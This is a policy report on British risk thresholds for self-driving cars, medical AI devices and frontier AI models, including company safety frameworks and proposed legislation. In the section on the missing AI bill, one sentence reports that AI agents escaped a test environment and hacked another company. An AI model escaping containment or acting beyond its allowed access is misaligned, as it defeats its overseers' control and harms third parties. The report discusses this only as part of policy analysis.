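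The usual reply is that if self-driving cars are already safer than the traffic they would replace, delaying them to make them safer still means more people die in avoidable crashes. Respondents also warned of higher costs for developers and fewer companies entering the market.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on the length of the delay. If cars meeting the lower standard prevented 100 deaths a year, and cars meeting a higher one prevented 200 but arrived three years later, the higher standard would catch up in total deaths prevented after six years and be ahead from then on. But the early cars would probably improve with experience on real roads, which would make this comparison unfair to the lower standard. The government's consultation paper gives no estimate of the delay or the lives at stake, so nobody can do the real calculation.

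Its two arguments are also somewhat at odds. If the first fleets are too small to measure their safety reliably, they are probably too small to save many lives. The harm from delay comes later, because a postponed start also postpones the large fleets. This seems to favour starting with the proposed standard and tightening it as the fleets grow, as several respondents suggested. The Act allows this but does not require it.

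### What members of the public thought the standard meant

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on government-commissioned workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Before the workshops, 37.9% of those surveyed considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles. Afterwards 72.6% did, and most of the change came from people who had been unsure.

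The increase is hard to interpret because participants disagreed about how good a careful and competent driver is. Some placed the standard among the top 5% of drivers, while one thought half of all drivers met it. People accepted the benchmark only once it was clear that it meant better than average. The organisers, who had shown participants a graph presenting careful and competent driving as a "golden standard", recommend criteria that equate it with the very best drivers. The draft statement sets a lower standard, so some of the support may be for a stricter rule than the government has proposed.

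When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants who answered chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety outcomes and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Participants said they distrusted information from the manufacturers.

Public views on risk can rest on poor information. In a survey described in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. Their average guess was 11,402, less than half the official figure. People who think human driving is safer than it is will probably see less reason to accept a machine that only matches it.

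### The pilots that may come before the standard

The consultation on the draft statement closed in September 2026. Industry broadly likes the draft but wants it to be more precise. ITS UK, a transport technology body with more than 200 members, calls for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Road safety groups had their own criticisms in 2025, but people on both sides of the argument over how strict the standard should be complain about vagueness.

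Passengers may be riding in driverless cars before Parliament votes on the matter. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, describes companies that are testing vehicles in London and hope to carry passengers by the end of the year. The government approves tests, and Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, has no say in them. A passenger service needs a separate government permit, which requires TfL's consent. TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide but has not set a date for it.

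The Assembly's transport committee heard that cars had hesitated, made unexpected manoeuvres and interacted poorly with the emergency services. It was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's complicated streets. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless services began there, also questioned the operators' claims. The pilots could provide some of the missing British evidence, though the government expects them to be too small to be statistically conclusive.

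### The UN regulation on automated driving

Carmakers sell the same models in many countries, so Britain is trying to keep its standard in line with international rules. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved a regulation on automated driving systems, now numbered 185. More than half of the 62 parties to the underlying 1958 agreement voted, and they backed it unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

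The regulation is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. At the end of January 2027 it will become law for the parties that accept it, unless more than a fifth of all 62 parties (at least 13) object first.

The regulation requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life. They must also use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Each vehicle must record safety data, and manufacturers must keep monitoring the vehicles' performance once they are on the road. In general, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

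The regulation contains few pass-or-fail tests. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring and safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough). Two companies could therefore gain approval with different ideas of the careful driver. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies this concept, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records. A company could compare its system with a model of a reference driver, or show that the system behaves in the right ways.

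Regulators are still working out how to apply these rules. In September Britain listed requirements in the regulation that have no matching provision for assessing them. In October Japan warned that when a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash if they can't follow how the model reached its decision. A safety case for such a car presumably has to rely more on test results.

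### Self-driving cars and the five questions

The law mainly counts deaths and injuries on the road as harms, but it also counts traffic infractions that hurt nobody. On fairness, the draft statement says that self-driving vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group of road users. Several respondents feared that the cars' sensors might detect people with darker skin less reliably, and pointed to facial recognition as a precedent. As with facial recognition, there is no numerical limit on how large such a difference may be. The statement does not cover cyber security or the handover of control to a human, which it leaves to other rules.

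The safety baseline for self-driving cars is explicit, which is unusual among British rules on AI. It has two parts: how safely a careful and competent driver drives, and how safe the roads would be without self-driving cars.

The requirement allows as much risk as such a driver would cause, but nobody has measured that amount. It is stricter than matching today's average, and how much stricter depends on how officials eventually define the driver.

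Parliament set the standard and must approve the statement. The Transport Secretary then decides on each authorisation. Workshop participants wanted much the same arrangement, with government setting the benchmark and independent bodies checking it.

A carmaker has to persuade the government with evidence before its cars go on sale as self-driving, whereas a police force does not have to do so before using its cameras. The carmaker must keep supplying evidence once the cars are on sale. The Transport Secretary can suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while officials investigate, and a single traffic infraction is enough to justify suspension or a fine.

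## Medical AI in Britain

Medical AI comes under a much older law than self-driving cars do. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover wheelchairs, heart valves and diagnostic software, while Northern Ireland follows EU rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the regulations. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the agency's job is to ensure that devices work and are "acceptably safe", with benefits that justify any risks. The regulations set no numerical threshold for what is acceptable, and in practice the manufacturer is usually the first to choose one.

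### How software becomes a medical device

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The maker's labels, instructions and advertising show what it intends. If two companies sold the same image-recognition program, one to help hospitals find tumours and the other to help photographers sort pictures, only the first would be selling a medical device.

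The regulations then sort most devices into four classes by risk.

| Class | Example | Who checks the device before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Wheelchair | The maker alone, in most cases |
| IIa | Hearing aid | An approved body |
| IIb | Ventilator | An approved body |
| III | Heart valve | An approved body, in the most detail |

An approved body is an independent organisation that the MHRA has designated to assess devices. The MHRA does not approve each product itself. The maker of a Class I device declares that the device meets the requirements, registers it with the MHRA and can then start selling it.

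These classes were designed for physical equipment. Software counts as an "active" device, a category meant for machines that need a power supply. An active device that allows direct diagnosis is generally in Class IIa or above, but one that fits none of the specific rules falls into Class I by default. A company can argue that its program only informs a doctor's decision and so belongs in Class I, where the company can certify it without outside review. The EU's newer device law puts most software of this kind in a higher class.

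According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, an official British commission found that makers have declared many AI devices to be Class I, which leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood. The commission thought some of these products might need outside scrutiny before use.

### The risk-benefit test

Every device, whatever its class, must pass the same basic test. Any remaining risks must be "acceptable risks when weighed against the benefits to the patient", a phrase the British regulations take from a 1993 EU directive. The maker must also reduce risks as far as possible, first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings to users. This resembles the Health and Safety Executive's duty to keep adding precautions, but the device regulations set no upper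 limit on risk like the executive's one in 10,000 for members of the public. A very dangerous device can pass if the patient has enough to gain, which is why surgeons may implant heart valves that sometimes fail.

Most makers show that they have met the test by following ISO 14971, an international standard on risk management for medical devices. The maker lists the ways the device could hurt someone, including through foreseeable misuse, and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It compares the estimates with its criteria for acceptable risk, adds controls where a risk is too high, and estimates again. If a risk still fails the criteria and no further control is practicable, the maker may accept the risk by showing that the medical benefits outweigh it. Finally, the maker judges all the remaining risks together and plans how to collect information once the device is in use.

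ISO 14971 does not specify an acceptable level of risk but requires the maker to set its own criteria. The maker has to take account of regulations, the state of the art and the concerns of those affected, but two companies with similar products can still set different criteria. One might accept one missed melanoma for every 1,000 patients its software sends home, and another only one for every 5,000. An approved body can challenge the looser figure if the device is in Class IIa or above. If the device is in Class I, nobody outside the company has to see the figure before the product goes on sale.

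### A worked example: ruling out skin cancer

The NHS already uses AI to help detect skin cancer. The hardest case for the risk-benefit test is a tool that assesses a photograph of a mole and discharges the patient without a doctor's review. In Great Britain, such a tool would probably be in Class IIa, the same class as a hearing aid.

Suppose family doctors refer 10,000 people with suspicious moles, of whom 600 have cancer. Dermatologists examining everyone referred would detect 95% of the cancers. The tool detects 97% and clears 70% of the people without cancer. These figures are invented, but they show how much the choice of baseline matters.

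Adding the tool raises the number of missed cancers from 30 to 47, if the dermatologists' mistakes are independent of the tool's. The tool misses 18 cancers, fewer than the 30 the dermatologists miss on their own, but it does not replace them. It passes the other 582 people with cancer on to the dermatologists, who miss another 29.

| Arrangement | Cancers missed | People seen by a dermatologist |
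|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists see everyone | 30 | 10,000 |
| Tool detects 97% and clears 70% of healthy people | 47 | 3,402 |
| Tool detects 99.5% and clears 40% of healthy people | 33 | 6,237 |

The last row shows the same tool at a more cautious setting. As with the match setting in facial recognition, the maker can trade one kind of error for another, and it is hard to say which setting is right without knowing how the NHS would use the time saved. If waiting lists are long, freeing two-thirds of appointments might let doctors treat many cancers months earlier, which could easily outweigh missing 17 more cancers, but it probably would not if waits are already short. It also matters which cancers the tool misses, because melanoma can kill quickly, while the most common skin cancers rarely kill.

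A maker could truthfully claim that this tool is more accurate than a dermatologist, yet a hospital that installed it could still miss more cancers. A good risk assessment would cover the whole sequence of care, but the phrase "benefits to the patient" does not specify whether to compare the tool with a doctor, the existing service or a long wait.

Accuracy of this kind is fairly easy to measure. If the tool detected 99 cancers in a row, its maker could be 95% confident that it detects more than 97% of cancers. Showing that it detects more than 99.5% would take about 600 in a row, which would require a trial of about 10,000 people at the cancer rate assumed here. Such a trial is large but feasible, whereas a fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to establish its death rate. Medicine therefore lacks a numerical limit less because of missing data than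 because devices vary so much, since a 3% miss rate could be excellent for one disease and terrible for another.

### The National Commission

For some years the UK government thought the existing law was broadly adequate. *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, its reply to the Regulatory Horizons Council, an advisory body, said the regulations appropriately covered the risks most associated with medical AI. It promised that changes to the law would remain "light-touch" for software, with guidance to deal with problems such as bias.

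In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory group with no statutory powers. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is an eye specialist who also studies regulation. The commission's call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). HTN reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, 61% considered the requirements for clinical evidence insufficient, and 65% wanted more monitoring after sale.

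People choose whether to answer a call for evidence, so these percentages do not measure opinion among the public or doctors. They do suggest that many people who follow the subject closely think the rules are too weak, which would be surprising if the main complaint were red tape.

The commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its main criticism was that the present rules suit products that stay the same and can be assessed once. AI products may change often, and may perform differently in a hospital with different patients, equipment and staff. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, told the MHRA that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but the point is familiar in machine learning.

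The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, as MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) confirms. Acceptance commits it to less than it might seem. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the timetable:

- draft guidance by December 2026 on how makers should manage changes to AI devices
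- a consultation in 2027 on which software counts as a device and in which class
- a plan by spring 2027 with dates and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations

### What would change in the threshold and what only in monitoring

Several of the announced reforms would change how strict the risk-benefit test is in practice, but none replaces the test or sets a maximum error rate.

Reclassification would probably matter most. Moving a product from Class I to Class IIa would require an independent assessor to accept the maker's evidence before the first sale, though the wording of the test would stay the same. A company that had set itself lenient criteria would then have to defend them to the assessor. The commission also wants a clearer definition of a medical device, which could bring some software under the test for the first time or confirm that it is exempt.

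Staged authorisation could loosen the entry requirement. The commission compares it to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Hospitals that had shown they were ready would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the model would receive fuller authorisation if it performed well there. In the skin cancer example, a maker whose tool had detected 99 cancers out of 99 could begin supervised use, with dermatologists still examining every patient, and collect the other 500 cases during that period. The evidence for the tool would be weaker, but a doctor would also examine each patient, so the risk to patients need not be higher. This depends on doctors continuing to check carefully, and they may stop looking very hard after seeing a tool be right several hundred times. The government has so far promised only to explore the idea.

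The new approach to updates could raise or lower the threshold. The commission says the current framework makes it difficult to keep a model up to date, although a model may need regular updates to stay safe. It wants the MHRA to be able to authorise planned changes in advance. For example, the MHRA might agree that a maker can retrain its tool every six months provided that the tool still detects 97% of cancers in a fixed test. Such an agreement would set an explicit numerical limit for each product, which British device law has mostly avoided.

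The remaining reforms concern what happens after sale. The commission recommends continuous monitoring, more regular reports on performance, a public database of safety information and fines for makers that break the law. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (Flashman, 2026) also lists a shift in the balance of evidence towards the period after a device reaches the market. The MHRA has already started work on this period. *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (Healthcare Today, 2026) reports that the third phase of the agency's AI Airlock, a programme in which companies try out new regulatory methods with the MHRA, will test ways to monitor devices already in use.

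Monitoring also needs a threshold for how much worse a tool may become before a hospital switches it off. Suppose the skin cancer tool's detection rate slipped from 97% to 94%. Its misses would double, but in a hospital with 60 cancers a year that would mean only about four misses instead of two. An unchanged tool would miss four or more by chance about one year in nine, so regulators would have to pool results from many hospitals to notice the decline. They would also have to find out about the misses, which is difficult when the tool sends patients home without a doctor examining them. Some patients whose cancers were missed would return months later with more advanced disease, perhaps to a different hospital. Police have the same difficulty finding out about wanted people who walk past a camera unrecognised.

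Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the charity that supported the commission's research, thinks the main question is whether the NHS has the staff, skills and systems to do this monitoring. If it doesn't, gathering evidence after sale instead of before would in effect lower the standard.

### The same question put to a chatbot

Someone worried about a mole can also send a photograph of it to a general chatbot and ask whether it looks dangerous. The law treats the chatbot very differently from the specialised tool, even though the two may give much the same answer and either answer may lead the person not to see a doctor.

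The maker of the specialised tool has to keep a risk file, produce clinical evidence, satisfy an approved body if the tool is in Class IIa, and report serious incidents. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot and makes no medical claims for it probably has none of these duties, because it has not given the chatbot a medical purpose. Consumer and data protection law still apply, but neither requires the company to find out how many cancers the chatbot misses, so nobody has to set an acceptable miss rate for it.

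Regulators have good reasons to rely on the maker's stated purpose. They can establish it from documents, whereas a chatbot has too many possible uses to list. Encyclopaedias and search engines have long given people medical information without counting as devices, and a chatbot may help people who would otherwise have asked nobody. But the rule gives companies a reason to say nothing about medicine. A developer that tests its chatbot on skin cancer and advertises the results may take on all the duties of a device maker, while a competitor that doesn't mention medicine avoids them, even if just as many of its users ask about moles.

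Hospitals already encounter this boundary with ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and writes the notes. Under recent MHRA guidance, quoted by HTN, products are not medical devices if they are intended only to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. The guidance advises users to consider what safety steps they need to take, which leaves much of the work to hospitals. A summary that omits an allergy could kill a patient. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, is examining the technology's use in hospitals. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) calls it a good example of AI that is spreading before people fully understand its effects on safety.

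The exemption is reasonable because a clinician reviews the notes, but this safeguard can fail because a busy doctor may not read them closely. When a patient uses a chatbot at home, nobody reviews its answers.

### Medical AI and the five questions

The harm that counts is physical injury to patients, including injury from a missed or mistaken diagnosis. The commission also wants regulators to treat unequal performance between groups of patients as a safety problem. The Health Foundation drew a similar principle, among others, from workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, which was that AI should not lead to worse care for any group. As with police cameras and self-driving cars, there is no limit on how much performance may differ between groups.

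The law weighs a device's risks against its benefits, and the size of the benefit depends on what would have happened to the patient otherwise, so there is no fixed baseline. Denniston argues in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare* that "absolute safety" is not really available in medicine and that a failure to innovate can endanger patients as much as a failure to regulate. The government makes the same argument against delaying self-driving cars. In medicine, the argument is stronger where patients have no good alternative than where the existing service works well.

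The risk allowed varies with the benefit and has no general ceiling. The workshop participants made accuracy their top priority and regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. A tool that discharges patients by itself does not obviously meet that condition, and involving a dermatologist in every case would remove most of the reason for having the tool.

The maker of a medical AI product first decides, using its own criteria, whether the product meets the test in the medical device regulations. An approved body reviews that decision for products in the higher-risk classes, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can intervene later. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) separately advises the NHS on whether a product is worth using. Ministers made the regulations. Parliament will vote on the safety principles for self-driving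 cars, but it has no such vote on what the medical device test means in practice.

British manufacturers must show that a medical device meets the requirements before they sell it, though makers of Class I devices assess their own products. American regulators instead clear many devices on evidence that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The commission's reforms would require more British companies to submit their evidence to an outside assessor, and to keep providing evidence throughout the product's life. The developer of a general chatbot would still not have to prove anything about its medical answers, unless the 2027 consultation changes what counts as a device.

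## General-purpose models in Britain

No British law limits the risk from a general-purpose model or makes a developer test one before release. Laws on data protection and discrimination still apply to what people do with a model, in keeping with Britain's preference for regulating uses of AI. Only voluntary arrangements cover the model itself. A government institute tests the models that companies agree to share, and companies announce for themselves which risks they would find intolerable.

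### Testing by the AI Security Institute

The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes AISI as the first state-sponsored organisation in the world to focus on the safety of advanced AI. The institute's staff test models before and after release for capabilities that could cause harm. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models reached the public.

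AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its early access depends on the companies' goodwill and has come under threat. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin recorded in *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* that the Commons technology committee was already worried in 2024 that AISI might struggle to get models before release if it couldn't compel companies to share them.

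AISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model either, whereas a car that fails the self-driving test may not be sold as self-driving. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Outside testing matters most in those cases, since a company that agrees its model is dangerous has its own reasons to fix it.

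AISI is not asking for stronger powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wants to help industry develop good practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. Keeping research and enforcement separate has some merit, because companies may share more with a laboratory that cannot punish them. But another body would then have to handle enforcement, and Britain has no such body for frontier models.

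### How companies set their own limits

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which are policies meant to put these promises into practice. Under the European Union's code of practice, companies can use such frameworks to help show that they comply with the law, but Britain has no equivalent.

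A typical framework uses "if-then" rules to tie each capability threshold to safeguards. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the company must have safeguards of a specified strength, such as filters that block harmful requests and security that prevents theft of the model. If the company cannot put these in place, it should pause.

The strength of a company's safeguards implies a level of acceptable risk, even if the company never states one. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to get a model's help with such a weapon, and one in 1,000 of those who get that help would carry out an attack. Filters that stop 99% of these people let ten through, so the chance of an attack is about 1% a year. Filters that stop 99.9% let one through, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and real attackers would rephrase their requests and try again.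 Still, a company that accepts 99% is accepting ten times as much risk as one that requires 99.9%, and readers of its framework may be unable to tell which standard it uses.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that each company state its risk tolerance (the most risk it will accept) as a probability and a severity of harm. Outsiders could then dispute the figure, and would notice if the company later relaxed it.

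### What the frameworks contain

Working at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from a proposal that combines risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power with newer AI practices. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the relevant text and explained their reasoning.

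Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted, on each criterion, the best commitment any of the twelve had made.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best commitment on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks, including risk tolerance | 17% | 39% |
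| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that gave a probability and a severity for each of its main risks would presumably have scored far higher.

Companies could fix much of their governance by copying one another, because most of the practices in the criteria are already in use somewhere in the industry. But copying would not fix their risk analysis, where the best commitments of all twelve companies combined would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to analyze the risks of frontier models well.

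A low score does not prove that a company behaves dangerously. Stelling and colleagues judged whether a commitment appeared in the document, and a company may do more or less in practice than it writes down. The scoring involves judgement, and the criteria come from an earlier proposal co-written by one of the study's authors. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Even so, the frameworks are a poor substitute for a legal threshold, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a threshold they cannot find in the text. Many companies also write that they "may consider" steps as important as pausing development, and some have weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

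Part of the difficulty is that established methods suit products with a specific purpose. The maker of a skin cancer tool can list the ways it might hurt a patient, because the tool does one thing. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that most standards for managing AI risk date from before general-purpose models and were written for narrow systems. A standard risk assessment begins with the intended use, but the developer of a general-purpose model also has to consider unintended uses, which depend on how people prompt the model and which tools they connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

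### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

A company can also loosen or tighten its limit by choosing what to compare its model with. If the limit is on marginal risk, the risk attributed to the model depends on which dangers the company counts as already present.

Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack would be 1.0% without AI models. The models already on the market have raised it to 1.4%, and a new model would raise it to 1.7%. Two companies have each promised not to add more than half a percentage point.

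| Baseline | Risk the company counts | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI models | 0.7 points | No |
| Models already on the market | 0.3 points | Yes |

Although the two promises read the same, one company would have to withhold the model while the other could release it. Comparing companies' limits is therefore pointless unless each company also states its baseline.

A baseline that includes rival models also rises as new models are released. If ten new models each add 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, each one passes, but together they raise that chance from 1.4% to 4.4%. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. British law avoids this problem for self-driving cars by comparing them with a careful human driver, a standard that does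 not fall when a company launches a worse car.

One reasonable argument for counting rival models is that if a would-be attacker can get the same help elsewhere, holding one model back protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. This is most convincing when the rival model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards. It is much weaker when the rival model's developer could still add safeguards or has not released it yet. A company could address both points with two limits, one on the risk its own model adds and another on the total risk once the model is out. The second limit would be awkward for any one company to apply because it depends on what all the others do, so setting it seems more like a job for a government.

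### The AI bill that has not appeared

British politicians have discussed a law on frontier models for more than three years. In August 2023 a Commons committee urged the government to commit that November to a "tightly focused" AI law, and warned that an election might otherwise delay one until the end of 2025, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Labour's 2024 manifesto then promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

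After Labour won, the commitment became vaguer. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out a government's planned laws, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and no bill followed. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content, but Rough reports that they had not used this power by October 2026.

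Pressure grew in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked another company. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. According to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, senior officials admitted to MPs on 13 October that the government had not decided how or when it would act (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

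### Prior approval and a ban

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, made the most far-reaching proposal. Its inquiry had begun with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, and it concluded that whoever is best placed to prevent harm should be responsible for doing so. The committee says large developers are currently far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

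*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026) describes the committee's proposal for an AI bill and a new regulator. The bill would sort AI systems by risk and place heavier duties on the riskier ones. A system with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy it, and the regulator could take systems off the market.

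It would be illegal to develop very powerful AI systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, "which risk causing widespread and very serious harm", including by evading human control. In the Health and Safety Executive's terms, this would place them in the unacceptable band.

The proposal leaves open how likely serious harm must be to justify a ban. Almost any powerful system carries some risk of serious harm, so a ban on every system that "risks" it could cover models already in use. A ban limited to systems that would probably cause such harm might come far too late. Parliament or the regulator would have to set the threshold. The committee wants a public consultation before the government settles the list of banned practices, and people could raise the question there.

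### Ten gaps and five approaches

In *Guardrails for growth*, published two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to the subject from the economy and national security. It cites estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that this will not happen if people do not trust the technology. Its ten gaps are:

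1. no definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds
2. no legal power to obtain access to models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. too few controls on training, containment and internal use before release
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
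9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

British law already fills several of these gaps for self-driving cars and medical devices, among them the fifth, on evidence before release.

There is good reason to define acceptable risk first. Otherwise, an official with the power to halt a release would have to decide case by case what was too dangerous, and a company could fairly complain that it couldn't have known in advance. Independent experts would also have trouble verifying that a model is safe enough without a definition of "enough". The definition need not be a number. Medical regulators use a test that weighs risk against benefit, although they have the advantage of knowing what each device is for.

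The committee thinks no single remedy would be enough and suggests that five may be needed: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention. It asks the government for a strategy that explains how existing and new laws would work together.

Of these, the duty to prevent harm would probably change companies' behaviour the most, though much would depend on its wording. No developer could prevent every harm from a model with millions of users. A duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable, as in health and safety law, could work without agreement on how likely a disaster is, but on its own it would not set a maximum for the remaining risk.

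### Why the government has not legislated

Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected a British law on mandatory testing in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that companies develop frontier models mainly in the United States and China, so a British law would do little to constrain them, and Britain could lose access to the technology it needs to defend itself. He called such a law "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

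The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), had called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. She also contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year, a ratio of one to 25,000. Much of the worldwide spending must go on chips and data centres, so the ratio exaggerates the mismatch, but AISI plainly has few resources for what it is trying to do.

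The worry about access is reasonable. If a strict British law kept hospitals and banks from using a new model that was very good at finding software flaws, while attackers abroad could still use it, the law would make the country less safe. The law also could not keep out open-weight models, which anyone can download.

How far this counts against testing depends on what the law would require. Reynolds warned about legislation designed to slow development. Metreweli had asked that testers be given access. Some companies already give AISI this access voluntarily, so making it compulsory should burden them little. The European Union already places duties on the same developers, and a British law that went no further would add less to their costs than a separate regime. Foreign carmakers and device makers also have to meet British requirements before they sell here. But Britain is a fairly small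 market, and a company with few staff for compliance might well launch elsewhere first.

The government made a similar argument about self-driving cars when it declined to go beyond the new UN regulation, which gave it an international standard to match. It hopes to create such a standard for frontier models through a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

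Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, gave an outline on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. These are aims rather than thresholds, and the experts would still need a standard to check against.

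Burnham acknowledged the danger. He quoted a letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), who believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Prime Minister also suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories, according to the transcript that Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Business Quarter reports that he has not ruled out introducing protections before the international talks finish. The government thinks the risk is serious enough to put at the top of the G20's agenda, but it is relying on companies to set their own limits until other countries agree.

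### Five questions with few legal answers

Companies choose which harms their frameworks cover, and they concentrate on a few catastrophic ones, such as biological or chemical attacks and cyberattacks. Most of the frameworks scored near zero for commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. Discrimination and loss of privacy, which concern the human rights committee, are mostly left to the laws on particular uses of AI.

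Companies have no common baseline for assessing their models. No British rule stops one company from comparing its model with a world without AI and another from comparing its model with whatever its rivals sell.

The law also does not specify how much risk is allowed. The companies have promised to set limits, but judging by their 2025 frameworks, none had defined its risk tolerance clearly enough for outsiders to compare it with the limit of one in 10,000 that the Health and Safety Executive applies to members of the public.

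Companies decide whether to release their models, and the frameworks often don't make clear who inside the company has the final say. Ministers consulted the public on facial recognition and held workshops on self-driving cars, but a developer in Britain has no duty to consult anyone when it decides how great a risk of catastrophe to accept.

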